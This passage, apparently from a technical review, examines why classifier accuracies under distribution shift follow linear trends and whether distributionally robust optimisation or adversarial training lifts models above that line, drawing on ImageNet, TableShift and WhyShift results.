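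Artificial noise can also break the trend, depending on its structure. Miller and colleagues added isotropic Gaussian noise, which is independent and equally strong in every pixel, to the CIFAR-10 test images, and R² was 0.44. They then used noise with the same covariance as the images, so that pixels that tend to vary together in the images also did so in the noise. R² rose to 0.93, as they had expected from a simple Gaussian model of the data. At least eight of the 19 artificial corruptions they tried on CIFAR-10 gave an R² of 0.94 or more. Many of the corruptions gave a more regular trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and they could not explain why.

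Very weak models are another exception on some test sets. Simple classifiers trained on ImageNet pixels lie fairly near the neural networks' line on ImageNetV2, but farther from it on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and one of the video sets.

### The correlation property

Because some shifts follow a line and others don't, Miller and colleagues defined what it means for one to do so. Take two distributions D and D′, a family of models, and an increasing function γ. The pair has the α-approximate correlation property for that family if every model f in it satisfies

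|γ(acc_D(f)) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ α

If γ is the baseline β, the left-hand side is the absolute value of the effective robustness ρ(f). The property then means that every model in the family has an effective robustness between −α and α.

They conjecture that this holds with α = 1% for the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, and likewise for ImageNetV2 and the satellite images, where γ is a straight line on the probit scale. The family consists of models trained with ERM on the ID training distribution. It excludes zero-shot models, which they had already found to deviate from the line, and models trained with DRO, so a robustly trained model well above the line would not contradict the conjecture.

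They also consider a stronger version plausible, in which the property holds for all "useful" models trained only on ID data. If so, DRO on the original training set could not produce more than a point of effective robustness on these shifts without making the model useless. Some condition like "useful" is necessary because mixing random guesses into a model's predictions lifts it above the line, but they couldn't find a satisfactory definition.

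Even the weaker conjecture is hard to test on CIFAR-10.1. With 2,000 images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, which is more than the tolerance. The conjecture also gives no rule for recognising in advance which other shifts have the property. Miller and colleagues leave that question open and suggest only that shifts similar to one with a linear trend will probably have one too.

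### Newer models

*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests more than 40 image classifiers, many of them newer than these experiments, on 192,168 generated images. The images cover 14 shifts, such as snow, fog and painting style, at increasing strengths. Across 16 ImageNet-trained models, the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy varied with the shift and its strength. For graffiti style, for example, the fitted line was steeper at the greatest strength than with no shift. A baseline fitted to a weak version of a shift may predict accuracy poorly under a strong version.

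The conclusion that ID accuracy, not size, explains the advantage of larger models is based on DeiT3, a family of image transformers in five sizes. The partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358, so larger models were slightly less accurate under the shifts than their ID accuracy would predict.

This conclusion seems to depend on where one measures ID accuracy. All five models score 91% or 92% on the benchmark's own unshifted pictures, but under the strongest shifts, accuracy rises steadily with size, from 77% to 81%. Size would therefore still have a clear benefit if accuracy on the unshifted pictures were held fixed. Similarly, ResNet-50 and the newer VMamba architecture both score 91% on the unshifted pictures, but 72% and 80% under the strongest shifts. The unshifted pictures may be too easy, since the small ResNet-18 does slightly better on them than the much larger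 ResNet-152.

Large language models have no single training task, so it is less clear what their ID accuracy would be. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses instead. For over 6,000 checkpoints (models saved during training), they plotted the loss on general text, L_x, against the loss on the correct answers to test questions, L_y. The points followed a curve of the form

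L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Replacing the Llama architecture with Mamba, which works quite differently, hardly moved the curve. Nor did changes to model size, context length or optimiser settings. Changing the pretraining data moved it substantially.

This resembles the image results but doesn't test the same claim. Neither axis shows accuracy, and the general text and the questions are not two versions of one task. One Mamba model never beat chance on a set of science questions, even though its loss on them followed the curve.

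*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) relates accuracies on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the 2025 edition of the AIME competition, by a straight line on the logit scale. It uses the line to test whether models released after the competition had an unfair advantage from seeing its problems in training. Across 90 models, the later ones were slightly above the line, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The study assumes the linear relation to look for contamination, so it is weak evidence for the relation itself.

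Results for models that take both images and text also cast doubt on the linear trend. *OODBench* (2026) tested a Gemini model with and without a prompt to reason in steps. The prompt lowered its accuracy on one OOD set from 77% to 69% and raised it on another from 57% to 69%. If accuracy on both sets rose with ID accuracy, both would have changed in the same direction.

*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models whose ID accuracies are within 1% of each other. In each pair, the model whose reasoning steps relied more on the relevant parts of the image lost 4–7% less under the shift. The comparison covers only eight models, and Miller and colleagues' conjecture does not cover them because of their pretraining.

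## Why do such different models fall on one line?

A nearest-neighbour classifier and a deep network have little in common, and two models with equal ID accuracy could classify quite different images correctly. Classical theory only bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a distance between the two distributions, so it allows models with the same ID accuracy to have different OOD accuracies within a band. For models to fall on a line, a single number that can be inferred from a model's ID accuracy must capture everything about the model that matters under the shift. Theories of the linear trend differ mainly in how they derive that number.

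The earliest theories assumed this linear relationship. Recht and colleagues imagined that the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets contain the same kinds of easy and hard images in different proportions. Suppose every model's error rate on hard images is three times its error rate e on easy ones. If 20% of the old images are hard, the total error is 0.8e + 0.2 × 3e = 1.4e. If 40% of the new images are hard, it is 0.6e + 0.4 × 3e = 1.8e. Every model's new error is then about 1.29 times its old error, so the models fall on a straight line.

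For ImageNet, the same team gave each image a hardness and each model a skill. They assumed that a model with skill s classifies an image of hardness h correctly with probability Φ(s − h), and that hardness is normally distributed with mean m and variance v. The model's accuracy is then Φ((s − m)/√(1 + v)). The probit of this accuracy is linear in skill on both test sets, so the two probits are linear in each other. If the new images are harder on average but their hardness has the same variance, the line has a slope of 1 and a negative offset. The real data are close to this, as the probit line through the top ImageNet network and Fisher vectors has a slope of 0.97 and an offset of −0.33. But it is unclear what "hardness" corresponds to, as Miller and colleagues object, and giving each model a single skill comes close to assuming the result.

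### A shift in a random direction

Miller and colleagues start by modelling the data as two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Given the label y, the input x follows a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction, so the data form two round clouds centred on μ and −μ. A linear classifier has a weight vector θ and predicts the sign of θᵀx.

The classifier is right when y·θᵀx is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Therefore

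Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)

Here, accuracy on the probit scale is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the decision boundary, in standard deviations.

The shift changes the mean and the noise:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Δ is a random direction of length 1. The constant α rescales the original signal, β sets how far the centres move in the new direction, and γ rescales the noise. Putting μ′ and σ′ into the accuracy formula gives

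Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In two dimensions that angle could be anything, but in many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 1/√d. The theorem makes this precise. If θ is independent of Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the classifier's distance from the line, on the probit scale, is at most

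(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

Take α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1. An ID accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645, and 0.7 × 1.645 = 1.151, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 87.5%. The theorem's margin around that prediction shrinks as the dimension grows:

| Dimension | OOD accuracy at 95% ID accuracy (probability at least 95%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 84.5% to 90.1% |
| 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) | 87.0% to 88.0% |
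| 100,000 | 87.4% to 87.6% |

A guarantee that covers 1,000 classifiers at once needs a margin only about 1.7 times as wide.

Miller and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 dimensions, and their logistic and ridge regression models fell close to the predicted line. (Ridge regression penalizes the squared length of θ.) So did nearest-neighbour and random-forest classifiers, although they are not linear and the theorem does not cover them. The theorem does not explain an offset like the one on ImageNetV2, because its predicted line always passes through 50% on both axes. The offset arises perhaps because ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of two.

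### What this implies for robust training

The formula does not include the training objective. The theorem covers any linear classifier computed from ID samples alone, including one trained with DRO on the original training set. So within this model, a robustly trained classifier should leave the line only if its training used information about the shift. This is an inference from the formula, since the simulations did not include DRO.

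With such information, the gain can be substantial. If θ has a cosine of 0.5 with Δ and ID accuracy is still 95%, the OOD probit rises by 0.25 to 1.401, and OOD accuracy is about 92% instead of 87.5%. In 3,072 dimensions, the probability of getting a cosine that large by chance is below 1 in 10¹⁶⁶. The information must come from a source such as extra data, or a person who chose the ambiguity set or group labels with the right shift in mind.

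The result depends on Δ being random and on the noise being equal in all directions. Miller and colleagues work through three changes that make it fail.

**A shift chosen with knowledge of the model.** In one simulation, Δ pointed directly against one classifier's weights and had a length of only 0.03. The noise (σ ≈ 0.03) was much smaller than in the example above, so even this small shift lowers the OOD probit by 0.47. For a targeted classifier with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy would fall from 87.5% to about 75%. Adversarial attacks on real networks are similar. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks classify 0–10% of images correctly under a common attack, while by 2021 an adversarially trained network could reach about 65%, with 91% on clean images. Robust training clearly beats the baseline in this case because the networks are trained on the kind of shift they are tested on.

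**A change in the covariance.** Suppose the original noise has a covariance matrix Σ that is larger in some directions than in others, and the shift adds independent noise of variance τ² to every coordinate. Then

Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ) and Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + τ²‖θ‖²)

The ratio of the two now depends on θ. In the simulation, 490 noisy coordinates had a noise variance of 0.5 and ten quiet ones had a variance of 0.005. The shift added 0.125 to each coordinate's variance, multiplying it by 1.25 in the noisy coordinates and by 26 in the quiet ones. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy would keep about 87% under the shift if it used only noisy coordinates, but would drop to about 60% if it used only quiet ones.

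A ridge penalty discourages the large weights that make a classifier depend on the quiet coordinates, so it improves robustness here. In the simulation, models with a strong ridge penalty did best under the shift, while models with an ℓ1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, did poorly. These results fit the CIFAR-10 experiment in which noise with the same covariance as the images restored the trend.

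This qualifies the inference about objectives. The ridge penalty uses no shifted data, only a guess that the new noise will be spread evenly. Some forms of Wasserstein DRO are equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the slope of the loss. For a linear classifier, that slope grows with ‖θ‖, so these forms should help in the same way. But the guess has to match the actual shift. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows that linear regression without regularisation learns no dependence on spurious features when data is plentiful, whereas adding a ridge penalty introduces some.

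Miller and colleagues added training data that carry information about Δ, using 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution whose centres had moved partly in the same direction as those of the shifted data. This raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. Models trained with the same number of extra examples lay roughly on their own line, although the theorem no longer guarantees one. Pretraining on broad data could raise models above the baseline in the same way.

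### Other routes to one number

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) reached similar results without a random shift direction in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*. They studied networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training only fits the last layer, and let the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features grow together. If there are more features than examples and no ridge penalty, the squared error on shifted data is an exact linear function of the squared error on ordinary data as the number of features varies. The slope is at least 1 for shifts they class as hard and at most 1 for easy ones. ImageNet models fit this pattern, with a slope above 1 on greyscale images and below 1 on images that annotators agreed about. The relation is only approximate with a ridge penalty, and it fails when there are fewer features than examples.

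LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, come closer to the question of objectives. They consider linear models that minimise a sum of convex losses plus a ridge penalty, on Gaussian inputs whose number of dimensions grows with the number of examples. In the limit, two such models with the same ID error rate have the same OOD error rate, even if they differ in loss function, sample size, penalty strength or label noise. When the shift adds no directions that were absent in training, the relation is

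log tan(π · err_OOD) = log tan(π · err_ID) + ½ log c

where c is above 1 if the shift gives more weight to features that the model learned poorly. With c = 4, ID error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% become 9.8%, 18.3% and 30.8%.

LeJeune and colleagues stress how similar this is to the probit trend. The match is imperfect because their transformation approximates the probit of twice the error rate, so the curve bends on an ordinary probit plot as errors approach 50%.

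The theorem does not cover DRO, because DRO minimizes a worst-case loss rather than a fixed sum of losses. Even a small departure from the theorem's assumptions can matter, since with an ℓ1 penalty instead of ridge, the relation holds only for shifts unrelated to the task. The relation also depends on the performance measure. In simulations, the error rate followed a single curve, but the logistic and hinge losses did not. A method could therefore have an unexpectedly low OOD loss without effective robustness in accuracy, which is a real possibility for DRO because its guarantee concerns loss.

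The bigger limitation is that these theories hold the features fixed, while deep networks learn their own. LeJeune and colleagues trained several networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits and tested them on a harder set of digits. Each network followed its own curve during training, and the formula fitted ResNet-50 poorly. The theory can explain why models with the same features share a trend, but it is much less help in explaining why a random forest and a ResNet share one.

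### Models that get the same images right

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) look at which images the models get right. They make no assumption about how the models work.

Better models get right most of the images that weaker models get right, plus others. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made errors independently, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of images. Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

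Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and their correct answers overlap perfectly. All three are right on 60% of images, the two better ones on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. After a shift, each of these 10% groups may make up a different share of the images. The first group's new share is the middle model's lead over the weakest, and the second group's is the best model's lead over the middle one. If both shares grow or shrink by the same factor, the three models stay on a straight line.

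So Mania and Sra need a second condition, that the shift doesn't change the layers too unevenly. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the layers' shares changed by factors from 0.69 to 1.38, plus an allowance of less than a percentage point. In the worst case, one layer grows to 13.8% and the other shrinks to 6.9%, which puts the middle model 3.45 points off the line through the other two. With the allowance, the bound is 5.5 points.

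Neither condition is enough alone. With perfect overlap but an unrestricted shift, the three accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model would be 20 points off the line. With independent errors and a shift as mild as ImageNetV2's, that model could still be 16 points off.

The guarantee is much looser than the trend it is meant to explain. Real overlap is imperfect, and if the weaker model may beat the stronger on up to 5% of images, the bound rises to 8.4 points, or 4.2 with the best-placed line. Yet the 66 models lie within about 1 point of the probit line. The bound is poor on CIFAR-10 because the shares of rare events change so unevenly. Similarity can explain why no ordinary model is far from the line, but these bounds still allow an effective robustness of 2 or 3 points. The theory also gives the probit scale no special status, since a line with one bend fits the ImageNet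 models almost as well (R² of 0.997, against 0.998).

This implies that a robust training objective has to change which images a model gets right if it is to raise the model above the line. A model that learns to classify the same images in the same order as other models will stay near the line unless the shift affects those images very unevenly.

Why the models are so similar is an open question. Mania and Sra ask whether the cause is the training data, the type of model or something else, and recent work on language models has only partly answered this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they give the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of results, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture or a similar size, agree more. More accurate models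 also agree more, which suggests that errors are not becoming more diverse as models improve. But these characteristics explain only 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines models' rough numerical estimates. Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.40 to 0.69 after removing a common trend with the size of the answer. Unlike in the 2025 result, errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main source of the shared errors, but shared training text and the wording of the questions both remain possible explanations.

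Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the pretraining data shifts the trend between losses, while changing the architecture hardly affects it, so shared data is a plausible reason that different models fall on one line. None of this work tests the overlap that Mania and Sra rely on.

### Curves and downward slopes

Under subpopulation shifts, the kind that group DRO targets, the trend is often a curve rather than a line. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models with ERM on each of several datasets. Typically, 90% of the training data came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the OOD test had equal shares of both. Across models, minority accuracy closely followed majority accuracy along a crescent-shaped curve. In controlled experiments, a stronger spurious correlation in the training data made the curve bend more. The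 shape persisted when they trained models from scratch and when they used training algorithms other than ERM.

In some ranges, better accuracy on the majority came with worse accuracy on the minority. For example, if majority accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while minority accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, ID accuracy rises from 86% to 89.5% but OOD accuracy falls from 70% to 67.5%. With a straight baseline fitted to such a curve, some ordinary models would appear effectively robust merely because of where they lie on the curve.

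In the Gaussian model, the likely reason is that a spurious feature is not a random direction. Training gives every model some weight on it, so the cosine between θ and Δ is not close to zero and can vary systematically with how well a model fits the majority. An objective that reduces this weight could raise a model above the baseline.

Noisy labels can reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows on synthetic and real data that label noise, together with nuisance features that are irrelevant to the task, can make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. For a linear classifier, the paper proves a lower bound on the OOD error and characterises the noise and nuisance features that make this error large.

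### Recognising a line in advance

None of these theories predicts which real shifts will have a linear trend. Miller and colleagues say this about their own model and the two earlier ones based on easy, hard or graded images. Mania and Sra's conditions can be checked, but only with labelled OOD data and the predictions of many models, which are enough to plot the trend directly.

A more practical test uses agreement, the rate at which pairs of neural networks give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line with an R² of at least 0.95, agreement follows a line with the same slope and offset. Where the accuracy trend is weak, as on the tumour and wildlife datasets, the agreement trend is weak too. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user could check for a line on new data before labelling any of it.

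The relation behind this test is less exact in theory than in the experiments. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) proves that in random-feature regression the lines for disagreement and error can have the same slope but different intercepts, and that a ridge penalty makes the relation only approximate. Liang and colleagues also found that agreement-based estimates are systematically too optimistic when the training data contain spurious correlations, so the test is least reliable for the shifts that group DRO is designed to handle.

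## Do robustly trained models rise above the line?

In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, a classifier leaves the line only if its training reflects something about the shift. Robust training methods build in an assumption about the shift, but in experiments on natural shifts, that assumption is rarely good enough to lift a model above the line. Most of the evidence concerns adversarial training and data augmentation. There is less evidence on DRO itself, and it comes mainly from tabular data.

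### Robustness methods on ImageNet

Taori and colleagues compared the 78 ordinary models behind their baseline with 86 models that used adversarial training, special data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or changes to the network's architecture to improve robustness. They tested the models on seven natural shifts, meaning shifts between unaltered images. Three were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The other four came from measuring both accuracy on single frames and consistency across neighbouring frames in two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

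Variants of ResNet-50 give the fairest comparison because they share a parent model. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the single video frames, only variants trained on more data had consistently positive ρ and τ, and their gains were small. On ImageNet-A, the robustness methods made little difference.

Data augmentation did help on single frames from YTBB-Robust:

| ResNet-50 trained on images with | ρ | τ |
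|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | +6.9 | +1.8 |
| Pixelation | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| JPEG compression | +5.4 | +6.3 |
| Noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression | +4.8 | +5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +3.6 | +4.0 |

These networks meet both criteria set by Taori and colleagues, but the same augmentations did not help consistently on the other shifts. The linear trend is also noisier on YTBB-Robust, so a model a few points above the line there may not be unusual.

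Many of the 86 models did resist the artificial changes they were designed to withstand, such as added noise or adversarial attacks. Taori and colleagues tested whether these models also resisted natural shifts by measuring the correlation, across models, between robustness to artificial changes and effective robustness to natural ones.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
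|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The moderate correlations on video frames may arise because blur and compression are common in video and resemble some of the artificial corruptions. But a correlation with effective robustness may not be causal. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted effective robustness on these shifts better than most artificial measures, yet models trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness.

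### Higher effective robustness with lower accuracy

Of the 86 models, the adversarially trained ones are the closest to Wasserstein DRO. Their clearest success was in the consistency tests, where Taori and colleagues plotted a model's accuracy on one frame against its accuracy on the worst frame in a neighbourhood of about 20. The adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the line on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

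Yet on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 variants had an average τ of −8.5 points despite an average ρ of +4.3. Both can be true because adversarial training had also lowered their ID accuracy. The definitions of the two scores give

τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))]

The first bracket is the change in height above the line. The second is the change in OOD accuracy that the line predicts from the change in ID accuracy.

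If the plain ResNet-50 lies exactly on the line, so that ρ(f) = 0, the second bracket must be −8.5 − 4.3 = −12.8 points. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on single frames enough that an ordinary network would lose 12.8 points on the worst frames. The adversarially trained networks lost only 8.5, so they avoided a third of the expected loss. On YTBB-Robust, the average ρ was +3.9 and the average τ was −0.7, so under the same assumption the expected loss was 4.6 points and the networks avoided most of it.

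The adversarially trained networks are more consistent across frames. One would expect this from their ambiguity set, since neighbouring video frames differ by small changes and adversarial training prepares a network for these. Random guessing can also raise ρ while lowering accuracy, but it can't explain this result. A network that guessed on one frame in ten would get through 20 frames without a guess only 12% of the time, so its worst-frame accuracy would fall sharply.

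The best result for adversarial training comes from ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Taori and colleagues analysed it separately from their seven main shifts. One adversarially trained network, which also had extra layers to remove noise from its internal features, had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of +5.7. Another network, trained with a method called AdvProp that adds adversarial images to the ordinary ones, had a ρ of 7.5 and an accuracy of 57.8%, the highest of any model without extra training data. A combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, reached a ρ of 11.2. (Some models with extra data did better still, with a ρ of up to 29.1.)

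Adversarial training can therefore beat the line on a natural shift and also improve accuracy. Its formal guarantee doesn't explain why, because the guarantee covers only small perturbations of the training photographs, and paintings differ from them much more than that. The method probably helped by changing which features the network relies on, though the extra layers may account for part of the first network's gain.

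### What the ImageNet results say about DRO

None of the models Taori and colleagues tested was trained with CVaR, a divergence ball or group DRO. They wanted to include DRO models but knew of none already trained on ImageNet.

This matters because later work gives a different impression. Miller and colleagues write that earlier research found no improvement over ERM from a range of robustness methods, and they include DRO in the list. They name three shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the satellite images. As support they cite Taori and colleagues, the WILDS benchmark by Koh and colleagues, and a comparison of domain generalisation methods by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. (Domain generalisation methods train on several labelled domains, such as hospitals, to prepare a model for unseen ones.)

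The results on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet come from Taori and colleagues, who had no DRO models, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used other image collections. Of the three shifts, the cited work could therefore have compared DRO with ERM only on the satellite images from WILDS. The statement may still be true of all three, but for DRO on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, it is an extrapolation from other methods.

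### DRO on tabular data: TableShift

The best source for direct tests of DRO is *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), which compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether a patient has diabetes. In each task, the OOD data come from a group absent from training, such as another region or type of school.

The 19 methods include DRO with χ² and CVaR ambiguity sets, and group DRO with the training domains as groups. Both train a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network, so the matched comparison is an MLP trained with ERM. Gradient-boosted trees, such as CatBoost, are another important comparison. They add up the predictions of many small decision trees and are often the best models for tabular data. Gardner and colleagues tried 100 settings for each method and kept the setting with the highest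 accuracy on held-out ID data.

Here are the results on six of the tasks, with ID accuracy followed by OOD accuracy:

| Task | What shifts | MLP with ERM | MLP with DRO | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low college completion rate | Type of institution | 94.7% → 84.5% | 95.0% → 86.2% | 95.7% → 88.5% |
| Diabetes | Race | 87.7% → 83.2% | 87.6% → 83.2% | 87.7% → 83.3% |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 84.1% → 81.5% | 84.4% → 81.9% | 84.9% → 82.5% |
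| Student's next answer | School | 93.3% → 58.3% | 93.2% → 58.3% | 94.3% → 58.4% |
| High lead level in a child's blood | Poverty level | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Estimated risk | 73.4% → 53.8% | 74.5% → 43.1% | 72.7% → 58.2% |

In four of the six tasks, DRO's OOD accuracy is within half a point of the plain MLP's. CatBoost matches or beats DRO on OOD data in all six, although it is not trained for robustness.

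DRO helps most on the college task, where it raises OOD accuracy by 1.7 points over the plain MLP. But it also has a slightly higher ID accuracy, and on this task small differences in ID accuracy go with large differences in OOD accuracy. A line fitted on the probit scale to the published accuracies of the nine models trained without a robustness method has an R² of about 0.95. For a model with DRO's ID accuracy, the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 86.2%, which matches DRO's actual accuracy. DRO's effective robustness is therefore about zero, with a margin of error of at least 2 points because the OOD test set is small. Group DRO has an OOD accuracy of 82.9%, which is 1.3 points below the line.

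In the loan task, DRO does much worse than the plain MLP. Three other models, one of them an ordinary transformer, have exactly the same pair of accuracies as DRO. This suggests that all four predict the same outcome for every applicant, which is right for 74.5% of the ID applicants and 43.1% of the OOD ones. The ID test set is so small that 74.5% has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too wide to distinguish such a model from a better one. The failure therefore has more to do with how the researchers had to choose settings than with DRO. The lead task is similarly uninformative because nearly every method scores the same.

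### A smaller drop without a better model

Gardner and colleagues also averaged each model's accuracies over the ten tasks that have several training domains. On a plot of the averages, the ordinary models lie along one line, and the robustness and domain generalisation methods lie along a parallel line to its left. They conclude that these methods reduce the drop in accuracy by lowering ID accuracy without raising OOD accuracy.

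A point to the left of a rising line is also above it, so the methods on the left-hand line have positive effective robustness by Taori and colleagues' definition. The college task shows that a model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate on OOD data than an ordinary model. Invariant risk minimisation, a domain generalisation method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every training domain, has an ID accuracy of 87.9% and an OOD accuracy of 74.6%. The line through the nine ordinary models, extended down to 87.9%, predicts about 63%. The method's ρ is therefore about +11 points, although its OOD accuracy is 10 points lower than the plain MLP's.

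Extending the line is risky because no ordinary model has an ID accuracy below 93.6%. The result also has a likely explanation unrelated to robustness. Another domain generalisation method has the same OOD accuracy of 74.6% despite a different ID accuracy, so both may be giving the more common answer for almost every college in the OOD set. That would be something close to the guessing trick occurring in a real benchmark.

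DRO itself doesn't follow this pattern on the six tasks above. Its ID accuracy is never more than 0.1 points below the plain MLP's, but it mostly gains no robustness.

Some features of TableShift could bias the comparison. For tasks without an obvious choice of OOD group, Gardner and colleagues picked the one on which tuned tree models lost the most accuracy. This should put the trees at a disadvantage, yet no method consistently beat them. DRO may also have been at a disadvantage because it was tested with an MLP, which is often a weak model for tabular data. Gardner and colleagues tried some combinations of robust objectives and stronger networks, and the overall results were similar, but they describe these tests as exploratory.

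### When the line itself is weak: WhyShift

Across all of TableShift's tasks and models, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.81. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Awadalla and colleagues as evidence that ID performance is a strong predictor in question answering too. In TableShift, ID accuracy and the change in the proportion of positive labels together explain more than 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. The training method could still matter, because that figure pools 15 tasks whose OOD accuracies differ enormously, and a gain of 2 or 3 points on one task would barely affect it.

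Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, fitted a separate line for each shift and found much weaker trends. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers 22 methods, including DRO, tree ensembles and methods for fairness or unbalanced classes, each trained with 200 different settings. They also used a tuned tree model as the reference to estimate how much of the accuracy loss came from concept shift, a change in how the label depends on the inputs.

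| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.501 |
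| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |

Liu and colleagues created the shift from younger to older people artificially, by changing the mix of ages, because nearly all the natural shifts they found in their data involved a large element of concept shift. Among the 169 pairs of places or times where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87%.

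With an R² of 0.19 or 0.04, ordinary models are also scattered widely around the line, so a position above it is weak evidence about a training method. Liu and colleagues also fitted each line to all 22 methods, including DRO. DRO's own results therefore influenced the baseline, and its effective robustness can't be read off the plots.

Their comparison of raw accuracies still shows that the ranking of methods changed from shift to shift and that the results of DRO varied greatly with its settings. In an extended version, published in *Management Science* in 2026 under a new title, they compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of distributions. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning mattered more than the choice of ambiguity set, which is evidence against the idea that DRO only needs a better-shaped set.

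One of their case studies suggests why. A tree model trained to predict income in California had an accuracy of 81.7% there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added a variable for how well a person speaks English, the model's accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. ID accuracy hardly changed, so it predicts almost none of the 8.3-point gain in Puerto Rico. Without that variable, two people with identical records can have different income prospects in the two places, and reweighting the records can't recover the missing information.

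### Comparisons without a line

Gardner et al. and Liu et al. plot DRO's ID and OOD accuracies alongside those of other methods and report linear trends, but neither team fits a line to ordinary models alone. Two other studies test DRO but don't relate its OOD results to ID accuracy.

The larger one is *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024). They trained models on census data from one US state and tested them on another, for 7,650 combinations of states and tasks. Five of their 22 methods were forms of DRO, with ambiguity sets based on CVaR, Wasserstein distance and several divergences. They counted how often each method came first, ignoring cases where the winner led by 1 point or less.

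A small network that processed each record through a pretrained language model won 85% of the clear contests on income, 78% on moving home and 45% on public health insurance. The five forms of DRO together therefore won at most 15%, 22% and 55%, and probably much less, because tree models were also competing. These win rates can't separate robustness from general quality, but they do show that on two of the three tasks, DRO was seldom the best choice for someone using a model in a new state.

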